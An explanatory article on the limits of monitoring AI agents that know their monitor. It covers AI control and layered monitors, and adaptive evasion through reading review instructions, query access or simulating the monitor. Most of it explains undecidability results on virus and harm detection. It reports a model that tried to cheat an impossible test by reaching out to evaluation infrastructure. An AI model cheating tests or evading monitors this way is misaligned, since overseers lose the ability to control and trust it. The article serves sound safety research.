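# Can monitors catch AI agents that can read the monitor?

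## Monitors, and the ways an agent can know one

In AI safety, a monitor is any program or person that inspects an AI agent's output or actions to stop or report forbidden ones. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like edit files, run commands and search the web. Developers monitor agents because they cannot yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. But agents read a lot, and some of what they read is about their monitors. Working out what a monitor can still guarantee once the agent knows how the monitor works takes both mathematics and evidence. Computer security researchers have spent forty years on a closely related problem, detecting computer viruses.

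Suppose a software company lets a coding agent write changes to its product. The code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file, and each change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that someone has to accept before the change takes effect. A second AI model reviews every pull request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers such a service, called Code Review. Several specialised agents read the change in the context of the whole codebase, look for logic errors and security holes, and comment on the lines where they find them. A team can adjust what the reviewers flag by adding a file named REVIEW.md or CLAUDE.md to the repository. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) announces a similar feature for its own AI reviewer, which takes plain-language instructions from a file called copilot-instructions.md. According to GitHub's documentation,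 instructions can apply to the whole repository or to particular paths within it.

The reviewer's instructions are among the files the coding agent works on. A sample REVIEW.md in Anthropic's training material, for example, sets out separate passes over the change for bugs, security and compliance with the team's specification. It also defines which findings count as important, caps minor remarks at five per review, and lists what the reviewer should not report. An agent that can edit the repository can normally read this file and learn what the reviewer looks for and what it skips.

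The product is meant to help teams catch mistakes, and its findings neither approve nor block a change, so it is not a flaw that the coding agent can read the reviewer's instructions. An honest agent would read them to write better code. The access is a problem only if the agent is trying to get something past the reviewer, a possibility studied in the field of AI control. The term covers safety measures that should work even if the agent is working against them, so a fair test has to assume an agent that tries to defeat them.

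### How developers monitor agents in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one frontier AI agent watching another, alongside the security and network monitoring that companies already run. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such monitors by what they read. Some review the agent's actions, which are its tool calls (requests to run a command or use a program) and its outputs. Others review its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many setups review both.

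Access to an agent's written reasoning matters because an action often looks the same whatever its purpose. An agent may use the same command to delete a folder whether it is tidying up or destroying a record, and its reasoning may show which. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions in practical settings, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. It found frontier models generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose signatories include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also cautions that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of oversight. It may also be fragile, and AISI's recent tests suggest that several of the properties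 it depends on are weakening.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring that the company runs on its internal traffic. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it runs instead of the text it produces. The next layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and the last is people, who respond. Layering usually lets the checks that need few resources cover everything and keeps the more demanding ones for cases that look suspicious. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people or models play the attacker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats monitoring as one barrier among several, alongside blocking safeguards and sandboxing, which confines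 a model to a closed-off computing environment.

Ordinary security tools are still useful. AISI describes a test of hacking ability that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information.

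In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out that AI monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents that developers use inside their own companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. They want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy.

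Much of what all these monitors look for does not involve an agent trying to evade them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. When a monitor finds something, it can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. An agent that has read the review instructions can adapt its strategy to the monitor in a way that mistakes do not, so a good record of catching mistakes is weaker evidence than one would hope that the monitor will catch such an agent.

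### Before, during and after a run

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, and divides the oversight of AI systems into three stages. Developers audit a model before they deploy it, monitor its activity while it operates, and investigate incidents afterwards. The same division works for a single program or task.

A *pre-run check* is a monitor that judges a program or plan from its text before it runs. The code reviewer in the opening case is one, and so is a virus scanner that examines a file before the user opens it. A pre-run check can examine the whole program, but it has to predict from the text what the program will do later, on inputs that may not exist yet.

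A *runtime monitor* sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. A simple example is a program that checks each command against a list of rules before letting it run. The monitor only has to judge the next step given the earlier ones, not predict the whole run. But it has to decide quickly, because the agent waits for each decision.

An *after-the-fact audit* examines the record of a run that has already ended. OpenAI described one for its internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that a monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each interaction after the session ended, checked the tool use and reasoning for signs of conduct at odds with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. An audit can be slow and thorough, and it covers the whole run. However,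 it can't undo actions such as sending an email, and it depends on a record that the agent has not altered.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a *miss*, when it lets through a forbidden program or action, and a *false alarm*, when it blocks or reports a permitted one. Much of the literature calls these false negatives and false positives. As an invented example, suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 changes by a coding agent, 20 of which are forbidden.

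| | Blocked or reported | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Permitted changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate is the share of forbidden changes that get through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted changes that the monitor stops or reports, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The monitor raised 65 alarms, and only 16 of them, about a quarter, were for forbidden changes. When forbidden changes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that reviewers spend much of their time on harmless ones. The natural response is to make the monitor less sensitive, but that tends to produce more misses.

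Misses are also much harder to count, because a miss raises no alarm and can only be identified if someone knows the right answer from another source. AISI faced this problem with a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on manually identified examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. They still treat the monitor's totals as a lower bound.

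A monitor is *sound* if it has no misses, and *exact* if it also has no false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve: a monitor that blocks everything is sound, but it is unusable. For many rules, the fewest false alarms a sound monitor can have depends on whether it has to judge before the run or during it.

The 20% miss rate is an average over the twenty forbidden changes in the sample. An agent that knows nothing about the monitor and produces a similar mix of forbidden changes will get through about one time in five, but if the four missed changes have something in common, an agent that knows what it is may get past the same monitor far more often. Security researchers use the term *adaptive adversary* for an opponent that chooses its behaviour after learning how the defence works. A measured miss rate guarantees nothing against such an opponent unless the people who measured it let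 the adversary adapt first.

### What the agent may know

How far an agent could adapt depends on what it knows, and "knows the monitor" can mean quite different things.

At a minimum, the agent may know that a monitor exists. Developers would find this hard to hide from a modern model, because they publish accounts of their monitoring, the press reports on them, and such text can end up in the training data of later models. A company may also tell the agent.

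An agent that knows the *general design* also knows what sort of monitor it faces, what the monitor reads and roughly what it looks for. Public documents supply some of this. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring names each layer. Shared files can supply more. In the opening case, the repository contains the review instructions, which spell out the criteria. An agent that has read them knows much of what distinguishes this reviewer from any other use of the same model.

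With *query access*, the agent can submit examples to the monitor and see its verdicts, but not its code. Ordinary work can create this access without anyone planning it. For example, a reviewer that comments on each pull request gives a coding agent a verdict each time, and users want the agent to revise its work in response. An agent can have query access to a monitor without knowing anything about its design, so the degrees of knowledge do not follow a strict order.

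*Full access* means that the agent has the monitor's code or weights and can run a copy. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they determine how it responds. An agent can get full access if the code is public, if the monitor uses a model whose weights anyone can download, or if the files are on a machine that the agent and monitor share.

A monitor built from the same model as the agent is an intermediate case. The agent does not normally have its own weights as a file it can run at will, so it lacks full access to the monitor. Still, the agent's own reading of a text may predict the monitor's reading fairly well, especially if the agent also knows the monitor's instructions. How well it does so needs to be measured. Extra training for the monitoring job or different instructions would make the two readings less similar, and the monitor may see material that the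 agent does not expect it to see.

Last, if a monitor makes random choices, the agent may or may not see them. The monitor might, for example, inspect one action in ten, picked at random. A *secret draw* is a random choice by the monitor that the agent cannot see before it acts. An agent with full access knows the one-in-ten rule and can run the program that applies it, but this doesn't tell it whether its next action will be inspected. To know that, it would have to see the draw itself, perhaps in a readable log where the monitor records its choices in advance. A developer can therefore publish a monitor's entire code and still keep the draws secret.

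### Programs that read programs

Mathematics is most informative about full access, and the argument is older than the electronic computer. It starts from the fact that a program is also data. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, an essay by Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, explains this with a toy computer. Its memory is an endless row of numbered locations, each holding a number. It has only three instructions, which raise a stored number by one, lower it by one, or jump to a given line of the program if a stored number is zero. From these a programmer can build addition, then multiplication as repeated addition, and eventually an imitation of anything a real processor does. A jump can also lead back to an earlier line or to itself, so even a one-line program can run forever.

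If each instruction is written as a number, a program becomes a list of numbers that can be stored in memory like any other data, so one program can take another as its input. Pre-run checks depend on this, since they read a program as data. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed how to build a *universal machine*, which takes the description of any machine and that machine's input, simulates the machine step by step, and ends with the same output. A software monitor is also a program, so an agent with full access to it can hold it as data and simulate it, given enough time and memory.

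Turing also showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Evans shows why two approaches fall short. Simulating the program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a million steps may stop at the next one, and the same is true of any other limit. Watching for a repeated state identifies some programs that run forever, because a machine that returns to exactly the same memory contents and next instruction must repeat the same steps forever. But this misses programs that never stop and never repeat a state, such as one that keeps writing to fresh memory.

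The failure of two methods proves nothing about a third. Turing's proof disposes of all of them at once. Suppose somebody had a program, HALTS, that took any program's description and always gave the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever". Then a programmer could write another one, CONTRARY, that works like this:

1. Run HALTS on the description of CONTRARY.
2. If the answer is "stops", go into an endless loop.
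3. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS returns "stops" and stops if HALTS returns "runs forever", so HALTS is wrong either way. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own description, and the rest of CONTRARY is ordinary programming. The assumption that HALTS exists must therefore be false.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every input. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop. This is easy for many programs; one with no backward jumps, for example, always stops. But the proof of undecidability shows that any checker must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for at least one program. It doesn't show how common such programs are or whether anyone would have a reason to write one.

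CONTRARY defeats HALTS by running its own copy of HALTS to completion and then doing the opposite of what the copy predicts. This is the extreme case of full access, and it works because HALTS has to give its answer before CONTRARY acts. Evans also uses the halting problem to show that perfect virus detection is undecidable.

The proof concerns computers with unlimited memory, but every physical computer has finite memory and so can be in only finitely many states. In principle, one could therefore determine whether a program that takes no outside input will stop by simulating it for as many steps as the machine has states. If the program has not stopped by then, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. This procedure is always correct, but for a machine with one kilobyte of memory it could take more than 10^2466 steps.

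## Why no check can be right about every program

The argument that rules out HALTS also rules out a perfect virus detector. Fred Cohen made the connection in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). His definition of a virus, given in *Computer Viruses* (1987), is a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The program doesn't have to cause damage. One of Cohen's examples asks the user for permission, compresses the user's programs to save disk space, and attaches itself to each of them. It is useful and hides nothing, but it is still a virus because it infects other programs.

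This defines the detector's task precisely as determining whether the program will infect another one when it runs. A detector that does this from the program's text is a pre-run check.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

The argument has four premises.

1. There is a detector, D, that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program is a virus and "clean" if it is not.
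2. D is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of D and run it.
3. A program can obtain its own text and pass it to D.
4. Whether a program is a virus depends only on whether it infects other programs when it runs.

Cohen then describes a program he calls the contradictory virus. It runs D on its own text and does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

| D returns | What the program does next | What the program is | D's error |
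|---|---|---|---|
| "virus" | Skips the infection and does something innocent | Not a virus | False alarm |
| "clean" | Infects another program | A virus | Miss |

D always finishes, so one of the two rows must apply, and D is wrong in both. Copying D into another program is routine, Kleene's theorem lets a program use its own text, and the link between viruses and infection holds by definition. The only remaining assumption is that D exists, so that assumption must be false.

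No detector can always finish while also having no misses and no false alarms. Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. If false alarms are allowed, the detector can flag everything. If misses are allowed, it can flag nothing. If it doesn't have to finish, it can run forever whenever it is unsure.

The contradictory virus contains a fixed copy of D, so it either infects every time or never does, and anyone can tell which by running D on it once. The developer of D could then add the program to a list of exceptions. The repaired detector would get this program right, because the program still contains the old version of D. But someone could build a new contradictory virus around the repaired detector, and the repaired detector would get that one wrong.

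### Cohen's claim about behaviour

Cohen also concluded that detectors do no better if they watch what a program does instead of reading its text. His example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A compiler can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does so only when given particular inputs. Cohen argues that detecting the infection would require recognising those inputs by their appearance, and he had already shown that precise detection by appearance is undecidable. The 1987 paper therefore claims that virus detection is undecidable at runtime as well as in advance. Juan Tapiador, who writes the blog 3OHA, accepts the extension to runtime in *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024).

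However, the conclusion follows only if the detector has to predict from the input what the compiler will do. A runtime monitor can enforce some rules without that prediction. For example, if no program may write to another program's file, the monitor can block any attempt to do so, whatever the input was.

Cohen's reasoning does hold for a subtler rule, which lets programs write other programs but forbids them to write viruses. A compiler's normal job is to write programs, so a monitor enforcing this rule must decide whether the text a compiler is about to write is a virus, which is the original problem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves more generally that if a rule forbids delivering a certain kind of text, and no algorithm can recognise that kind of text, then no runtime monitor is exact for the rule. Cohen's claim about runtime analysis is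 therefore true of some rules and false of others.

### One virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen thought that a detector exists for any particular virus, even though none exists for all of them. This is true of viruses with a fixed text. For example, if a virus always begins with the same line, a detector can look for that line. But Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that no detector exists for some viruses that change their text as they spread.

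They treat a virus as a set of programs in which each member eventually produces all the others, and to which no other program could be added. A program that only makes exact copies of itself is a set with one member. A polymorphic virus, which takes different forms in different infected files, has many members. To detect a virus in their sense, an algorithm must finish on every program and return "infected" for every member of the set and no other program.

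Chess and White's example virus, W, replaces one part of itself with a randomly generated program each time it spreads. Most of the resulting programs are useless, but the replacement could contain any possible detection algorithm. So for any detector C, there is a program with the same structure as W that runs C on itself and does the opposite. If C returns "infected", the program exits without spreading, so it is not part of any virus. If C returns "clean", the program spreads and is a member of W. An appendix gives a version that uses a counter to go through all programs in turn instead of generating them randomly.

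Cohen had proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but that virus could differ from one detector to the next. Chess and White proved the stronger result that all detectors get one particular virus wrong. Their result also holds under a looser definition of detection, which allows a detector to report W when a program is infected with some other virus, because the program that C wrongly flags is not infected with anything.

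Chess and White expect the practical effect to be small, because W would not survive well in the world and no user would mind a false alarm on a program so closely related to one that spreads. They point out that every widely used scanner of their time would flag an enormous number of harmless files that have never been on anyone's computer. Good detection in practice means finding all the viable forms of a virus and raising very few false alarms on programs people actually have, and they see no reason to think this impossible even for W. But their theorem does refute the belief that anyone with a copy of a virus can always build a detector for it that has no false positives.

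In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988), Leonard Adleman modelled a virus as a function that turns each program into an infected version, and classified viruses by what the infected versions can do. Benign viruses neither cause injury nor infect. Epeian viruses, which he named after the builder of the Trojan horse, cause injury but don't infect. Disseminating viruses infect without causing injury, and malicious viruses do both. The classification includes damage, which Cohen's definition leaves out, and treats it separately from spreading.

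### Hiding the detector

Cohen's counterexample contains a copy of the detector, and so does the member of W that defeats any given detector. This suggests keeping the detector secret. Nobody could then write a program that runs it and does the opposite, so perhaps an exact detector could exist.

*A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, by Bergstra and Ponse, traces Cohen's contradiction to the detector having to predict everything the program will do, including how it will respond to the prediction. Bergstra and Ponse suggest a more modest test. Each program has a main course of action and a fallback, and the test judges only the main one. If the test finds the main course secure, the program carries it out, and otherwise it uses the fallback. Since the main course runs only after a favourable verdict, acting on the verdict cannot make it false. Bergstra and Ponse prove that such a test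 exists for programs with a fixed, finite number of states. But for programs with unlimited memory, whether the main course is secure is again undecidable, even though no program is contradicting a forecast about itself.

The underlying obstacle is the halting problem. Evans gives a proof that uses it directly:

1. Take any program P.
2. Alter P so that whenever it would write to a file, it writes to a temporary copy that the computer later deletes. P still stops or runs forever as before, but it can no longer infect anything.
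3. Add an instruction to infect a file after P has stopped.
4. Give the combined program to the detector.

The combined program is a virus if P stops and harmless if P runs forever. An exact detector would therefore show, for every P, whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no detector is exact.

None of the test programs contains the detector. Someone could have specified them all before the detector existed, and the detector would still get at least one wrong or fail to answer. A detector makes the same errors when its developer hides the code, because hiding it changes neither the detector's verdicts nor what the programs do. Secrecy does make the errors harder to find. Someone with full access to a detector can construct a counterexample by Cohen's method, while someone who has never seen it knows only that counterexamples exist and has to search for one.

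Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a difficult program that does not refer to any detector. It checks in turn whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, though mathematicians knew of no exception below 4 × 10^18. A detector might judge this one program correctly by luck, but an exact detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other conjecture that a program can test case by case in this way.

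Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same kind of reduction to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021). In their construction, as Pérez-Acle and Amer and colleagues describe it, a program simulates an arbitrary machine and does something harmful only if the simulation stops. A perfect test for harmfulness would then solve the halting problem. This rules out a perfect advance test that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out containing a particular system, for instance by running only programs shown to be harmless.

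The limits on detecting viruses and harmful acts are special cases of a theorem that H. G. Rice proved in 1953. Suppose a rule judges programs only by their behaviour, so that it treats two programs alike if they always do the same things. The rule is then undecidable unless it permits every program or forbids every program. Rice's original version concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for actions, since a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

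Their proof resembles Evans's. If the rule permits a program that never does anything visible, then for any forbidden program Q and any program P, we can build a new program that runs P invisibly and then behaves like Q. The new program is forbidden if P stops. If P runs forever, the new program never does anything visible, so it is permitted. An exact check would again reveal whether P stops. If the rule instead forbids doing nothing visible, the same construction works with a permitted Q.

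The theorem does not cover rules about a program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a program contains a banned phrase. It can also check whether a program performs some action within its first thousand steps, by running it for that many steps.

### What evidence can confirm

Since no check can apply a rule about behaviour correctly to every program, it matters whether a check errs by approving programs that break the rule or by rejecting programs that follow it. Pérez-Acle separates the two kinds of error by asking what finite evidence can establish. He imagines a pre-run check that can read a program and run a copy of it with no time limit. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that another program can verify in finite time. A class of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually confirms each of its members and never confirms anything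 else. On programs outside the class, the procedure may run forever.

Suppose a program must never open a certain safe. If it opens the safe at step 5,012, that number is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. But no method can confirm compliance for every safe program. Some programs simulate a machine and open the safe only if the simulation stops, so a certificate that such a program is safe would prove that the machine runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, we could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, by simulating the machine while searching for a certificate. Eventually, either the simulation would stop or the search would find a certificate.

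Pérez-Acle proves corresponding results for two other rules.

| Rule | Are all violations confirmable? | Is all compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Checking the secrecy rule involves running the program with each of two secrets and comparing the reports. Different numbers in the same place confirm a leak, but not all leaks are this easy to confirm. If one report is shorter, the program may have stopped publishing, or it may just be slow. Reports that match so far may also differ later. Under the rule about answering requests, an unanswered request may get an answer at the next step, and past answers don't show that the remaining requests will be answered.

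These cases depend on whether a finite record of visible events can settle the matter, regardless of what the program does later. Pérez-Acle draws the practical lesson that a rule is easier to certify if it requires the program to visibly do something, such as publish a signed statement before acting. A program that has done so has complied, whatever it does next, but no finite record can establish that a program will never do something.

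A sound check for a prohibition must therefore fail to clear some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. Given a sound check, let q be a program that searches for a certificate that would make the check clear q, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the check would have cleared an unsafe program. The check is sound, so no such certificate exists. Then q searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the check never clears.

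The program q is about n bits long, because it consists of the check's own code plus a fixed amount of code for searching and acting. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checks, the fixed part came to less than 950 characters. The developer can add q to the list of programs that the check accepts, but the resulting check is slightly longer and omits another program. Every sound check omits infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, the developer could complete it by adding them all to the list.

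Cohen's detector had to finish, so the contradictory virus forced it into either a miss or a false alarm. Pérez-Acle's check may take unlimited time but must never miss a harmful program. Under those conditions, the program built to defeat this check is harmless, but the check cannot clear it.

### When an exact check exists

Amer and colleagues apply the same ideas to filters on a language model's outputs. They define a rule as a set of forbidden texts, and a pre-run check takes the user's prompt and the model's output and either blocks the output or passes it. They assume that the model could produce any finite text in response to some prompt. Under this assumption, an exact check exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning some algorithm can determine for every text whether the rule forbids it.

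An algorithm that decides whether the rule forbids a text can serve as an exact check. Conversely, anyone with an exact check can use it to decide whether the rule forbids a given text. They run the model on one prompt after another, trying all its possible random choices, until it produces the text, which by assumption it eventually will. They then give the prompt and the text to the check, and its verdict is the answer.

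If the rule is undecidable, every check gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a check made only finitely many errors, one could add a list of corrections to it and have an algorithm that decides the rule. A sound check never passes a forbidden text, so all its errors are false alarms, and it blocks infinitely many permitted texts. A check with no false alarms lets infinitely many forbidden texts through.

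The theorem depends on the rule, not on how the check works, so it also applies when the check is a language model. Some rules are decidable, such as a ban on any finite list of phrases. A rule that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but the same rule for statements that involve only addition is decidable. Rules about what a program will do when it runs are undecidable by the version of Rice's theorem above.

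Amer and colleagues also prove that if a rule forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine from a check's code whether the check is sound. Developers and auditors who want to certify a monitor therefore have no general method for finding out whether it has any misses, and neither does an agent with full access to it. The agent may still find out for a particular monitor, just as an auditor may prove a particular monitor sound.

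### Objections

Nobody needs a check that is right about every program, which is a reason to doubt that these theorems matter much, and Pérez-Acle partly agrees. A useful check has to accept the programs it must accept and refuse all the forbidden ones, but it may treat the remaining safe programs either way. Such a check can exist even if an exact one cannot. For example, the eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system examines small programs before they run inside the system's core. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

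Turning away safe programs may also do less harm than "infinitely many" suggests. Pérez-Acle's program q never does anything visible, so a program with a single instruction to stop would serve just as well, and any reasonable check would pass it. Amer and colleagues point out that several outputs may meet the same need, and that their theorem does not rule out a check that always passes at least one of them. If the code reviewer rejects a safe change, the coding agent can often make the same change in a plainer way. But Amer and colleagues caution against assuming that false alarms are harmless. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar technique that someone needed to recognise a vulnerability, though they don't claim that any filter has done this.

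Another objection is that harm is not a formal property. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements on web pages, which could be malware, an ad blocker the user wants, or something the user accepts in exchange for another service. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, argue that damage depends on people's values and intentions. A developer building a compiler replaces system files and recompiles programs, which is hard to tell from an attack on technical grounds. They also consider the usual undetectability results too pessimistic, because the standard mathematical model of a computer leaves out much of what matters about real infections, such as other programs to infect.

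The impossibility proofs apply to harm even without a complete definition of it, although the theorems themselves concern a stand-in. Pérez-Acle states that his forbidden action is a specified event and not a model of harm. Suppose everyone agrees that, on a particular company's system, deleting the customer database is harmful and doing nothing is harmless. Then take any program P, and consider a new program that runs P invisibly and then deletes the database. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, however people settle the disputed cases.

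The vagueness of harm is a bigger problem for positive guarantees. A monitor can be exact only for a written rule, and that rule may not cover everything its writers wanted to prevent. A monitor that perfectly enforced a ban on deleting the database would not stop an agent from corrupting its records.

A third objection is that the theorems concern how many texts a check gets wrong, not how often errors occur. Amer and colleagues agree, and show that the two are only weakly connected. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some finite list of texts covers, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A check that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else never misses a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. This works for any rule, including undecidable ones. But building the check requires knowing the right verdict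 for every text on the list, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can supply these verdicts for every possible list. Pérez-Acle likewise found that randomly generated programs seldom cause the trouble his theorems describe.

However, these averages assume that nobody is choosing outputs to defeat the check. To estimate the effect of an adversary, Amer and colleagues multiply three quantities: the probability that a given use of the model is adversarial, the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the check, and the smallest loss such an output would cause. The expected loss per use is at least this product, however low the average error rate is in ordinary use. Suppose that one use in 10,000 is adversarial, that half of these attempts succeed, and that each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use. The calculation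 applies to decidable rules too, and the theorems don't supply any of the three numbers, so someone has to estimate them for each system.

Real models have a maximum output length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. An exact check therefore exists in principle, because a table could list the correct verdict for each output. Amer and colleagues accept this, but they show that for an undecidable rule no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the corresponding check. They leave open how much computation such a check would need.

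## When agent and monitor have limited computing power

The undecidability theorems assume machines with unlimited memory. Every real computer has finite memory, so any question about what a program will do on it can be decided in principle, but doing so can take far too long. For a program that takes no outside input, it is enough to simulate as many steps as the machine has states, which is 2^m for m bits of memory.

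Melo, Máximo and colleagues considered this objection in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), later published in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They reply that checking a property of a finite computer takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need a still bigger one to check it, so there would always be an unchecked machine. They also suggest treating a question as decidable only if the work is feasible, which they put on the order of 2^80 steps. A machine with one megabit of memory could need 2^1,000,000. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second would finish 2^80 steps in about two weeks, but no computer will ever perform 2^1,000,000.

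Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that even if we consider only finite computers, no algorithm can certify safe behaviour on all of them. Suppose a program simulates some machine, does harm if the simulated machine halts, and quits if it runs out of memory. We can find out whether the program does harm on a particular computer by running it there. But it is harmless on every computer, however large, only if the simulated machine runs forever, and deciding that in general would require solving the halting problem. A developer who knows which computer the program will run on does not need a guarantee that covers all of them.

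### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. Suppose the input is L bits long and we have a judge, a function that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Then we can decide whether the network always behaves acceptably by running it on all 2^L inputs and applying the judge to each result. For an input of only 1,000 bits, roughly two lines of text, this would take about 10^301 runs.

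They also describe an approach that needs less computation, applying the judge while the system runs and replacing any output the judge rejects with a fixed acceptable one. This works for any system that always halts, and makes the judge a runtime monitor instead of a pre-run check. The main difficulty is writing the judge.

An agent is harder to handle than a single network because it runs a model in a loop, feeding the results of each action back in, and this loop may never end even though each call to the model does. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They would also limit the final states to about 32 so that human specialists could examine each one.

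Melo and colleagues argue that a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited too. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. For any machine M, we can write a program that receives a number n and outputs 1 if M stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. The program finishes on every n, but to find out whether it always outputs 0, we would have to know whether M runs forever. A developer therefore has to limit both the running time and the length of the inputs. Halting also doesn't make a system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, since the same methods can produce a system that always halts and always misbehaves.

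Exact checking is practical for very small systems. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 possible models with three states in his set-up and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden action and 894 do. He then tried a crude but sound check, which accepts a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. It rejected the other safe models because it was too simple, not because the problem was undecidable, since an exact check existed in every case.

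### What an exact check costs

Developers often limit how long a program may run. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, gives each transaction a computation budget and stops it when the budget runs out. Pérez-Acle asks how such a limit affects a pre-run check. Suppose the limit is T steps and the rule is that the program must not open the safe within them. An exact check then exists, because one can run the program in a sandbox for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. One might hope to get the answer sooner by reading the program's text.

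The proof that no exact check can always do this goes as follows.

1. Suppose D is a check that takes a program's text and the number T, always finishes, and always determines correctly whether the program opens the safe within T steps.
2. For each T, there is a program d_T that obtains its own text and runs a copy of D on that text and T, without any visible action.
3. If the copy returns "permitted", d_T opens the safe. If it returns "forbidden", d_T stops without opening it.
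4. If D is fast enough for d_T to finish running the copy and act within T steps, D is wrong whichever verdict it returns.
5. D is never wrong, so it must take so long on d_T that d_T reaches the limit before it can act.

The program d_T is a version of Cohen's contradictory virus with a deadline. In the last step, "permitted" is the correct verdict because the time limit stops d_T before it opens the safe.

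The theorem also gives the cost. Let t be the number of steps that D takes on d_T, ℓ the length of the input to D, c the factor by which running D inside another program slows it down, and c₀ the few steps that d_T needs to act on the verdict. Then, for an ordinary computer,

t ≥ (T − c₀)/c − ℓ.

The length ℓ grows only with the number of digits in T, so the first term dominates when T is large. In a made-up example where T is a billion steps and the slowdown is tenfold, D needs nearly 100 million steps to judge a program whose text may be a few hundred characters long. In the worst case, an exact pre-run check is therefore at most a constant factor faster than running the program in a sandbox for all T steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that any check faster than this on every program must sometimes make an error or give no verdict.

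The proof assumes only that programs can express any computation, use their own text, and run other programs without too much slowdown, so it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It doesn't limit how fast a check can be on average, or how fast a sound check can be if it rejects whatever it cannot clear quickly.

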